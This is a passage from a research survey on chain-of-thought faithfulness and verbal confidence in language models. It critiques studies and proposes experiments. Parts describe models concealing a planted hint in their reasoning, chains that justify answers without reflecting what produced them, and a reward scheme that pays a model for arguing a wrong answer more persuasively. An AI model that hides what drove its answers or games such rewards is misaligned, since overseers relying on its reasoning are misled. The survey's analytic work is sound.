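with both divergences added up over the tokens of the answer. Suppose the answer is one token, either A or B, and A has a probability of 0.9 with the whole chain, 0.7 with the supporting steps and 0.4 with no steps. Then $D_1$ is about 0.12, $D_2$ is about 0.18 and the unfaithfulness is about 0.39.

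To test the score, Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert had endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. On MATH, the answer's unfaithfulness score rose from 0.031 to 0.050. This was in the right direction but small, given that the model now had a hidden source for its answer. The score measures reliance on steps in the chain, so a hint in the prompt can affect it only indirectly.

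They then compared unfaithfulness with uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the model's token probabilities as it writes. Unlike explanation uncertainty, this comes from a single run. Less faithful answers were more uncertain in all ten combinations of model and dataset, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Unfaithfulness over the whole chain was at most weakly correlated with the uncertainty of the answer (0.04 to 0.24).

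They also correlated the unfaithfulness of each step with the uncertainty of that step. These are the results on MATH, where steps at distance 1 support the answer directly:

| Model | Answer | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.65 | 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B, free format | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
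| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.07 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.48 |

The first row uses GPT-6.1 Terra to identify the supporting steps. The correlation between certainty and faithfulness was weaker for steps further from the answer, and often became negative. For Llama 3.1 8B, early steps were less faithful the more certain they were. But when Qwen3-30B could reason freely instead of filling in a template for each step, the correlation stayed positive throughout. The reversal may therefore depend partly on the format.

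The strong result for answers could have a simple cause. Many chains end by working out the answer, which the model then copies. Copying involves almost no uncertainty and depends only on the last step, so both scores are close to zero. Both can rise when the answer is not a plain copy. If this is the cause, low uncertainty would show that the model had repeated its own conclusion, whether or not the rest of the chain was faithful.

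Faithfulness also did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-30B, using unfaithfulness to detect wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.63 on questions that combine facts from several documents. The AUROC was only 0.44 on both sets of mathematics problems, where wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones.

### Low uncertainty as a test of faithfulness

Low explanation uncertainty should not count as evidence that a chain is faithful. Most of the evidence for a link comes from early answering, which measures the chain's influence on the answer, and the direction of the link depends on how uncertainty is measured. The clearest result, from Liu and colleagues, concerns the certainty of the answer's wording and fades within a few steps of the answer. None of these studies tested whether chains that agree more are also more likely to disclose a planted hint,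 and chains can agree closely while all omitting the same hint.

High explanation uncertainty is more informative than low uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a chain is false. If a model justifies the same loan refusal with income in one sample and credit history in the next, the applicant shouldn't treat either chain as the model's general reason for refusing, though each might be accurate for its own run.

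A better experiment would combine existing methods. Researchers could plant hints in the questions, sample several chains for each one and keep the chains that switch to the hinted answer. They could then measure how well agreement distinguishes chains that acknowledge the hint from those that don't. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean agreement is useless as a test of this kind of faithfulness. They would have to compare questions of similar difficulty, because difficulty may affect both agreement and the need for a chain.

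Until someone has done this, it would be risky to select or train models for consistent explanations in the hope of making them faithful. A model can become consistent by learning one convincing explanation and repeating it, whether or not it is faithful.

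## Whether stated confidence comes from the written reasoning

A model might write three paragraphs of reasoning and then state 80% confidence in its answer. That number may come from an internal assessment of the answer that the written reasoning doesn't describe. If so, the reasoning wouldn't explain why the confidence was 80% and not 60%, though readers will assume that the number is based on it.

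These two possibilities overlap, because the chain can affect the number only through the model's hidden states, which depend on the text it has read and written. The disagreement is about which features of the chain matter. If the number depends on visible features, such as how many alternatives the model considered, a careful reader of the chain should arrive at roughly the same number. If it depends on the model's own evaluation of its answer, changing that evaluation should change the number even when the text stays the same.

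### A second model that reads only the chain

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that a model's stated confidence comes from its written reasoning. They gave a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions from five datasets, three factual and two mathematical. The model stated its confidence, from 0% to 100%, along with each answer. To make it reason for longer, they added the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped.

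Forcing the model to write 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, but on the factual questions the AUROC improved without any gain in accuracy. Podolak and Verma suggest that a chain of thought brings out the different answers the model might give within one response, as repeated sampling does across many.

Podolak and Verma then had a second model, GPT-4o mini, read only the chain and predict which of several candidate answers DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of this prediction as a score, where low entropy meant that the chain clearly pointed to one answer. The score predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The rank correlation between the score and the stated confidence was 0.57. They conclude that DeepSeek has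 no hidden confidence that it can simply read off, and that its stated confidence summarizes the alternatives in the chain.

Two scores can predict errors equally well and still disagree, so this conclusion doesn't follow from the similar AUROC values. Suppose answers 1 and 2 are right and answers 3 and 4 are wrong. One score ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4 from most to least confident, and another ranks them 2, 4, 1, 3. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but their rank correlation is −0.6.

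The correlation of 0.57 is better evidence, though it means the reader's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in DeepSeek's. Some correlation is inevitable when both scores tend to be higher for right answers. If 63% of the answers are right and both scores follow bell curves, two scores with these AUROC values would correlate at about 0.3 even if they had nothing else in common. So the reader recovered something more specific than whether the answer was right, but far from all of DeepSeek's stated confidence.

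Three details of the design make even that result hard to interpret:

- GPT-4o mini has its own knowledge of the subjects. It could find a question hard, or notice an error, without detecting anything about DeepSeek's confidence.
- Podolak and Verma added the correct answer to the list of candidates. When DeepSeek was wrong, this could give GPT-4o mini a strong alternative that the chain never mentioned, and so make its prediction less certain on exactly those questions.
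- The prompt told DeepSeek to reason about its confidence in the chain. GPT-4o mini may therefore have read some of that confidence directly from the text.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictors trained on past answer patterns did about as well as probes built for a particular model. An outsider can therefore predict a model's errors without knowing how the model arrives at its confidence.

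Even if a reader could perfectly predict a model's stated confidence from its written reasoning, that wouldn't show that the confidence came from the reasoning. An internal representation of doubt might lead the model both to write "I'm not certain about this date" and to report 60% confidence. The reader could then predict the 60% from the text, even though the text didn't produce it.

### An assessment formed just after the answer

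Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such an internal assessment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a Google DeepMind study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They gave it a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose, without reasoning, one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

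The model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back to the question and answer. Alternatively, it might assess the answer immediately and retrieve the assessment later. To find out, Kumaran and colleagues examined the hidden states at the line break just after the answer. Gemma processes text from left to right, so those states can't contain anything about the request for confidence, which comes later. They used several techniques:

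- Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to the hidden states. They took the average state at the line break for 25 high-confidence answers and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. Adding this difference in new cases raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence.
- Activation patching restores part of a damaged computation. They replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, which reduced confidence to the lowest level, and then restored the original state at the line break. Doing this in one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence.
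- Activation swapping moves a state from one question to another. When a high-confidence case received the line-break state from a low-confidence one, its stated confidence fell, although its question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised confidence.
- Attention blocking stops one token from drawing on another. Blocking the last token of the prompt from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the line break changed about 21%.

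Steering, patching and swapping had essentially no effect one token after the line break. The effects at the line break also appeared in earlier layers than those at the end of the prompt, as expected if the model forms an assessment first and retrieves it later.

The line break is not the only route, since patching it recovered only a quarter of the confidence. The attention-blocking result also depended on a short prompt. With the full prompt, blocking the direct path had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. Another test better shows how much the line break matters. Blocking all attention to the last token of the answer changed 50% of the ratings, but only 20% changed when the line break alone could attend to that token.

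Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the assessment is just a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden states at the line break explained a further 38%. They interpret the assessment as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was no more accurate than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

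These results contradict the claim that a model has no hidden confidence to read off. But they can't show that the model would ignore a chain of thought, because the main experiments didn't let it write one.

### When the model reasons first

Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. They had it write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and an answer, then gave both back to it and asked for a confidence level. It chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few low-confidence cases to study.

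Patching worked in Magistral much as it had in Gemma. After the researchers damaged the question, chain and answer, restoring only the state at the line break recovered a substantial part of the confidence. Swapping states also worked, mainly when a low-confidence case received a high-confidence state. But replacing the state at the line break with an average had no effect on Magistral's ratings, though it had disrupted Gemma's.

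Probes found that information about the eventual confidence level built up over the chain and peaked at its last token, where it was about as strong as at the line break, so Magistral could probably still get the information from the chain when the line break was disabled. Kumaran and colleagues consider this buildup compatible with retrieving a stored assessment, but it also means that the assessment develops while the model reasons. They don't report an attention-blocking test for Magistral, so they haven't ruled out that the model re-examines its chain when asked for a number.

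In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) show that a model's hidden assessment can also affect what it writes. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including the DeepSeek distillation that Podolak and Verma used. Whenever a chain proposed an answer, they interrupted it and asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings, which they call a confidence direction.

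In the DeepSeek model, subtracting this direction lowered stated confidence by 5.2 points. Adding it raised confidence by only 0.9, since many ratings were already near the top of the scale. The direction also affected whether the model changed course. Subtracting it raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by 0.40, and adding it lowered that probability by 0.34.

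Steering continuously, starting from a proposed answer in the middle of a chain, had larger effects. Averaged over the three models, adding the direction shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens, and subtracting the direction lengthened it by 2,511. Steering also changed how confident the wording was. So the state that controls the stated confidence can also shape the chain, and Podolak and Verma's reader experiment can't rule out this common cause.

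The chains also don't fit well with the idea that the stated confidence summarizes alternative answers. The DeepSeek model proposed only one distinct answer in 88% of its chains, though it proposed that answer nearly five times on average. But this count leaves out tentative guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X", and it comes from mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests, where chains may differ from those on simple factual questions.

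Steering shows what effects the direction can have, but it may not affect the model as much in normal use. Without steering, the DeepSeek model's position along the direction was unrelated to whether it settled on an answer, although it correlated with the probability of a word like "Wait".

### Changing the text

If a model's stated confidence depends on its written reasoning, editing the reasoning should change the confidence. It did when Yoon and colleagues edited the same DeepSeek model's chains of thought. They conclude that reasoning improves calibration mainly because the model thinks about the question, not because it reasons about its confidence.

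Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found much weaker effects in small models that answer questions about images. They replaced one part of a response at a time and measured how far the probabilities of the different confidence levels shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. This table gives the share of comparisons in which the shift was at most 0.1:

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same model after calibration training |
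|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, replacing the written reasoning noticeably shifted the original model's stated confidence in about four comparisons out of five. This suggests that confidence does depend on the reasoning, although they call it largely independent of what the model wrote. More surprisingly, changing the answer often made little difference. Calibration training made confidence less sensitive to all three parts, so a model can become better calibrated while its stated confidence depends less on its reasoning.

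They also hid increasing amounts of the response from the model before it gave its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75%, then rose when they hid everything. They treat this as evidence that the model doesn't rely on its reasoning. But suppose a model is 95% confident without seeing its reasoning and 70% confident after seeing it, because the reasoning contains a failed check. Hiding everything would then raise its confidence by 25 points because its confidence depended on the reasoning.

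The last test compared confidence just before the model wrote a phrase like "wait" or "let me recheck" with confidence at the end of that sentence. In Qwen3-VL-4B, confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and did not fall systematically. It therefore doesn't respond much to the words themselves. But if low internal confidence makes a model write "wait", as the steering results suggest it can, confidence would already be low before the word appeared, and this test would miss the connection.

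A model can also state different levels of confidence after the same written reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave a model identical partial chains with and without additional context, and the model's stated confidence was lower on average without it. A reader who saw only the chain could not predict that difference.

### Why the number can be inflated

Even if stated confidence comes from an internal assessment, it may leave out some of what the model represents about its answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They used two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question without a chain of thought, then gave its confidence from 0 to 99.

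Researchers took cases in which a model was confidently wrong and replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one. They kept the cases in which this sharply reduced confidence, then traced which connections in the network accounted for the drop. Removing 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones in those cases. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across datasets.

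Steering these components against overconfidence greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020. However, its Brier score was best at a weaker setting, at 0.146 compared with 0.161 where calibration error was lowest. Strong steering therefore seems to also remove some useful differences in confidence between answers.

In one example, the model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced such answers with the correct one ("politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") or something irrelevant ("board game"). All three replacements lowered confidence by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that the components express confidence in whatever the model said, whether or not it is true. This result is partly due to their selection of cases, since they kept only those in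 which the correct answer lowered confidence. Where the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different, so other parts of the network may respond to correctness.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much information a model's stated confidence leaves out. Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. The entropy of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and the main probe of its hidden states had one of 0.805. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this shows only that a more informative stated confidence was possible.

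Training the model to state better confidence values worked only partly. Cacioli's planned version kept only questions that the model usually got right, so it had few examples of low confidence to learn from, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. Including the other questions raised the AUROC to 0.774, but the model then stated either 5% or 95% confidence for nearly every answer, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The training targets were based on how many of ten samples were correct, which requires an answer key. The model may therefore have learned to recognize questions it tends to get wrong rather than to report an assessment it already had.

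### Confidence when a document contradicts the model

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether self-rated confidence reflects what a model knows when it reads something false. Eight models answered 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that supported a wrong answer. The models wrote their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave a final answer.

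On obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident if they had known the fact before seeing the document. The correlation was 0.134, so knowing the fact explained about 2% of the variation in self-rated confidence. The link may be stronger, because a five-point scale is coarse and Gemini chose 5 in 91% of its responses, but most of the variation still came from something else.

The ratings helped predict decisions. On obscure subjects, a model with lower confidence was more likely to accept the document's answer. The chains differed much less. When a model reached opposite conclusions about the same question under two sets of instructions, its two chains were 96% as similar as chains that reached the same conclusion. Jeripity Venkata recommends that people who monitor models look at expressed confidence rather than the argument.

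That advice goes further than the evidence. The similarity measure mostly reflects subject matter, so it can miss the one sentence that decides the answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar. The first time, it partly accepted a document's claim that Seki was a politician. The second time, it rejected the claim because it didn't match what the model knew. The confidence rating was 4 both times, so the difference appeared only in the text. The study is also correlational, and the rating always came after the reasoning, so the study can't show whether the reasoning influenced the rating.

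### How far the findings can be reconciled

Most of these results fit a single account. A model can assess its answer without writing a chain of thought, though in small models the confidence it then states is often little better than chance. Reasoning gives the model more to assess, and the assessment develops as the chain grows and can influence whether the model continues reasoning. The stated confidence draws on that assessment but is biased upward and leaves out much of the information. If this account is correct, Podolak and Verma are right that reasoning makes stated confidence more informative, but wrong to infer that there is no hidden confidence.

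In that account, the chain would be only one cause of the number. It also might not justify the number, since repeating a wrong answer could inflate stated confidence, much as it seems to inflate token probabilities in *The Cost of Reasoning*.

An experiment to test this account would change the chain and the assessment separately in one reasoning model, and record its stated confidence. Cheng and colleagues came close, since they compared steering with adding or replacing sentences in the chain. But in that comparison they measured whether the model continued reasoning, not what number it gave. The main difficulty is that editing a chain also changes the hidden states. Researchers could get around this as follows:

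1. Find the model's confidence direction.
2. Edit a chain, for example by removing the alternatives it considers, and record how stated confidence changes.
3. Make the same edit again, but reset the hidden states along the confidence direction to their original values.
4. Restore the original chain and change only the confidence direction, before the model reads the request for a number.

Suppose the edit in step 2 raises confidence from 60% to 90%. If the reset in step 3 brings it back to 65%, then 25 of the 30 points passed through the assessment. If confidence stays at 90%, the text may affect it in some other way. Step 4 tests whether the assessment can change confidence while the chain's text stays the same.

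Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction probably won't capture everything a model represents about its confidence. If the reset failed, the text may influence stated confidence by another route, or the direction could have missed part of the model's assessment. A successful reset would be easier to interpret, provided that resetting an unrelated direction by the same amount didn't have the same effect.

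## Whether the confidence a model shows matches its reasoning

A model's wording can show confidence even when it doesn't state a number. "The answer must be 12" sounds more confident than "maybe 12, but I should check", and readers notice such cues at every step of a chain of thought. The fourth question is whether this apparent confidence matches the reasoning behind it.

A model's confidence can differ from its chain of thought in two ways. The chain may sound more or less certain than the model's internal confidence warrants (a wording gap), or the model may be more confident in its answer than the reasons in the chain support (a support gap). If a model has an internal confidence of 0.95, writes that the answer is certainly B, and supports this with one irrelevant fact, it has almost no wording gap but a large support gap. If it were equally confident but wrote a flawless proof full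 of "maybe" and "perhaps", the wording gap would be large and the support gap small.

### Scoring the wording of a step

Researchers use the term faithful calibration for agreement between internal confidence and decisiveness, which is how certain a text sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced the measure for short factual answers in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) extended it to chains of thought in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They split each chain into steps at the blank lines and gave step $s_i$ the score

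$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

where $D$ is decisiveness and $C$ is internal confidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model rated the decisiveness. One of the examples in its instructions, "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France", has a rating of 0.689. If the model's internal confidence in that step were 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.211 = 0.789, and the wording would be too cautious. If it were 0.3, the score would be 0.611, and the wording would be too certain. Where Delle was actually born makes no difference to either score.

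A chain's score is the average of its steps' scores, so hedging too much in one step doesn't make up for hedging too little in another. If two steps have decisiveness of 0.5 and 0.9 but internal confidence of 0.9 and 0.5, respectively, the chain scores only 0.6, even though both quantities average 0.7.

Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways. Two, DeepConf and Recurrent Confidence Chain, use token probabilities as described earlier. For the third, they had the model continue the chain ten times from just before a step, and a small language model judged how many of the continuations were consistent with the original step. Because this takes a lot of compute, they sampled at most 20 steps per chain.

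DeepConf values can exceed 1, so Gani and colleagues divided them by 8, a number they chose after looking at the values in early experiments, and capped the result at 1. A raw value of 6 therefore becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would have made it 0.6. For a step with a decisiveness of 0.6, the faithfulness score would be 0.85 when dividing by 8 and a perfect 1 when dividing by 10. The level of these scores therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale.

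### What the dataset scores mean

A plain average over a dataset would give too high a score to a model that is nearly always confident and always sounds certain. Yona and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, because the gap between its expressed and internal confidence ranges evenly from 0, when it is fully confident, to 1, when it has no confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats 0.5 as the score for wording that is independent of confidence, and reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

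However, a model's wording can score well above 0.5 even when it is independent of the model's confidence. Suppose a model hedges every answer equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5. Its average gap is 0.25, so it scores 0.75, although its hedges give no information about its confidence. A score of 0.7 therefore does not prove that a model's wording tracks its confidence at all.

Gani and colleagues changed the dataset score because reasoning models tend to use only part of the confidence scale. Their version gives equal weight to every confidence level between the lowest and highest that a model shows. This avoids penalizing a model for levels it never uses, but makes high scores easier to get. If confidence ranges from 0.6 to 1 and doesn't vary within a chain, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.8, and one with a constant decisiveness of 0.8 scores 0.9.

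For the two reasoning models in the main comparison, scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, depending on the dataset and estimator. Gani and colleagues call this moderate, but they don't report what constant wording would have scored, so we can't tell whether the models did better than that. Correlation is a better guide because constant wording can't correlate with anything.

### Three estimates of the same chain

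The correlations depend heavily on how internal confidence is estimated. Over whole chains, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling. The table below gives the correlations for single steps, along with one chain that Gani and colleagues scored all three ways. In that chain, the reasoning model QwQ-32B correctly decides that a sentence from a legal ruling doesn't overrule an earlier ruling. The chain's steps have an average decisiveness of 0.565.

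| Estimator | Correlation with decisiveness, by step | Internal confidence in the example | Faithfulness of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.445 | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 0.210 | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Sampling | 0.163 | 0.880 | 0.615 |

The text is identical in all three cases, so a judgment about whether a chain's hedges are faithful applies only to the particular estimator they are compared with. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single uncertainty signal to put into words.

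DeepConf's correlation with decisiveness is the highest, but not necessarily the most meaningful, because some of it could come from phrasing rather than doubt about the claim. DeepConf measures how predictable the next token is, and hedged sentences may be harder to predict word by word.

Sampling has a different weakness in that it can give higher confidence to a short, simple mistake than to long, careful reasoning. In one test story, someone moves a logbook from the passenger cabin of a plane, where it belongs, to the cockpit dashboard, and the model is asked where another character, Charles, would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly answered the dashboard after three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer after 147 steps, with a sampling confidence of 0.535. The estimator measures whether a model would make the same move again from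 the same point. A simple mistake can be very stable in that sense, while a long chain has many points where it could have continued differently.

### Models that learn to sound cautious

The clearest finding comes from comparing two chat models with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. The training data were long chains of thought on mathematics and science that DeepSeek-R1 had written. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with Recurrent Confidence Chain as the estimate of internal confidence:

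| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithful calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Same model after reasoning training | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Same model after reasoning training | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

After training, both models sounded much less certain, and their chains contained more hesitation, self-questioning and corrections. However, their internal confidence had risen slightly, and DeepConf also rose for Llama, from 0.739 to 0.787. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes a model sound cautious without making the caution faithful.

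That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Both models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains, so they may have copied its hesitant style without its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning, where a model develops its own chains, might have a different effect. Imitation doesn't always lower the score, either. Another model, which started from the same base as Qwen3 8B and learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains, scored 0.785 on a set of expert-level questions, compared with 0.546 for Qwen3 8B. It sounded more decisive than Qwen3 8B and had lower internal confidence, which brought its expressed and internal confidence closer together.

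The decisiveness ratings may also exaggerate the change. Gani and colleagues rated each step as a whole, whether or not it made a claim, and an example in the rating instructions gives a pair of questions a decisiveness of 0.011. A step such as "What if I try the other formula?" would therefore probably count as very uncertain, though the model may only be deciding what to do next. Gemini's ratings also correlated more strongly with human ratings for short hedged statements (0.88) than for longer texts (0.63).

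Faithful wording is only as useful to the reader as the internal confidence it conveys. On the expert-level questions, QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. Its average decisiveness was 0.545, and its internal confidence was 0.820 according to Recurrent Confidence Chain. If its wording had matched that estimate, it would have sounded even more certain about answers that were mostly wrong. The comparison is rough because decisiveness describes the steps and accuracy describes the answers.

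### Prompts and training for faithful wording

Asking ordinary chat models for more faithful wording seems to work. In *MetaFaith* (2025), models that scored about 0.5 or less on faithful calibration gained up to 0.2 when prompted to express uncertainty. Some of the gain could come from hedging more overall, since a model that hedged every answer moderately would score 0.75. Yona and colleagues saw something similar with Gemini Ultra, an early Google model. A prompt raised its score on one dataset from 0.54 to 0.70, but its decisiveness still correlated only weakly with its confidence.

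Gani and colleagues tried two prompts on reasoning models. One asked the model to express its degree of certainty while reasoning. The other added a system prompt that told the model it was precisely aware of its internal uncertainty and gave it a fixed list of phrases to use, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07). For the two main models, neither prompt changed any score by more than 0.033. Accuracy sometimes improved a lot, for example from 63% to 77% for the distilled DeepSeek model on mathematics competitions. The wording may have failed to improve partly because these models already hedge, so they can't gain just by hedging more.

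Training is the more direct approach. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, took chat models' own answers, added hedges that matched how much the answers varied between samples, and trained the models on the result. The method aims to change how a model phrases its answers without changing which answers it gives. It addresses the wording gap for answers to factual questions, but a long chain of reasoning would be much harder to treat this way, because every step would need its own confidence estimate, and the three estimates above give different values.

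### Whether the chain supports the answer

The support gap needs a different measure, because a chain can be worded with the right degree of certainty and still give poor reasons. In an example from *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly chose "swallow" with almost total confidence, although its chain included the false claim that bats lay eggs. CoRA, the paper's method, is short for confidence-rationale alignment, where the rationale is the chain of thought.

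CoRA compares two numbers on multiple-choice questions. The confidence $C$ is the probability the model gives its chosen letter after writing the chain, divided by the total probability of all the options. The support $Q$ comes from a second language model, which judges whether the chain understands the question, uses relevant evidence, reasons coherently and leads to the chosen answer. Two further criteria depend on the subject, such as correct calculation in mathematics. The judge gets some background facts but not the right answer. The alignment error is the average of $|C - Q|$.

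Training combines the two numbers into an alignment score $T$, which must stay between 0 and 1:

$$T = 0.6\,Q + 0.4\,C - 0.6\max(C-Q,\,0) - 0.4\max(Q-C,\,0)$$

The reward for a response is then

$$R = A\,(1 + 0.2\,T) - 0.2\,(1-A)\,C - 0.1\max(C-Q,\,0)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the weights are the paper's own.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 but its chain gets a support score of only 0.4. The alignment score is 0.24 + 0.38 − 0.33 = 0.29. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 + 0.058 − 0.055 = 1.003. If it's wrong, the reward is −0.19 − 0.055 = −0.245. The model could close the gap by being less confident or by writing a chain that the judge rates more highly:

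| Response | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95, support 0.4 | 1.003 | −0.245 |
| Confidence lowered to 0.4 | 1.080 | −0.080 |
| Support raised to 0.95 | 1.190 | −0.190 |

Better support earns more than lower confidence when the answer is right, but lower confidence earns more when the answer is wrong, as we would want. The last column also shows a problem, which is that a model that keeps its wrong answer and its high confidence still gains 0.055 by arguing for that answer more convincingly.

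### Support and plausibility

Xiong, Liu and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on medical, mathematical and elementary science questions. They report that CoRA reduced the alignment error by up to 26.51% compared with the original models, models trained on worked examples and models rewarded only for right answers. Some individual reductions in the paper are much larger than this, and in a few cases another method did better. Each model trained on only 200 questions per dataset, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

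Alignment error can be low even when a model is poorly calibrated. In the largest reduction, CoRA cut the alignment error of Google's Gemma 2 9B on the medical questions from 18.3% to 6.0%, according to the main judge, and the average support score rose from 81% to 94%. Yet only 56% of the answers were right, and the calibration error was 42%. If the model was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its average confidence was still about 98%. The gap between confidence and support therefore narrowed mainly because the judge gave the chains higher support scores, and both were far too high given the model's accuracy.

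The judge reads the chain and has no access to the model that wrote it. At best it can tell whether the argument is sound, and when it lacks the knowledge to check a medical claim, it can only tell whether the argument is plausible. Neither judgment measures faithfulness, since an invented justification could get the top score. Xiong, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain may seem supportive without reflecting the model's decision process. Judges also differ, as two others gave the same Gemma chains average support scores of 84% and 79%.

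A better test would be to change the chain and check whether the model's confidence changes too. If someone deleted the key piece of evidence and the judge's score fell from 0.9 to 0.4, a model whose confidence depended on that evidence should also become less sure. If its confidence stayed at 0.95, the evidence was probably not the reason for it. This test would take fairly little compute, because $C$ is just the probability of a letter after a given text. The chain would have to stop before the answer, though, or the model might just repeat that answer.

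CoRA made it easier to tell from some chains whether their answers were right. Xiong, Liu and colleagues predicted correctness from surface features such as length, hedging, backtracking and the share of digits. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.741 after CoRA, compared with 0.592 after training on correctness alone. On medical questions, the AUROC was below 0.62 for every model and method. Readers may therefore have some success spotting mistakes from a chain's style in mathematics, but little in medicine.

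### Rewarding accurate confidence

Other researchers train models to state a confidence that matches how often they are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual way of training reasoning models, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that rule a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model loses nothing by being overconfident. They subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

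$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Since the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest expected reward, $p^2$, by stating its true probability $p$ of being right. With an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% gives an average reward of 0.64, while stating 99% gives 0.60. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone, such as the one in SaySelf, doesn't favor the most likely answer, because a model could get the full reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

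They tested this on Qwen2.5 7B. On a version of HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.37 with the usual reward to 0.03, while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where the average error after training on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the usual reward.

Their models also wrote an analysis of what they were unsure about, between the answer and the confidence. A reader would naturally take this as the reason for the number. To see how much it contributed, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, and asked the model with the usual reward to write one. These are the calibration errors on HotpotQA:

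| Training reward | With analysis | Without analysis |
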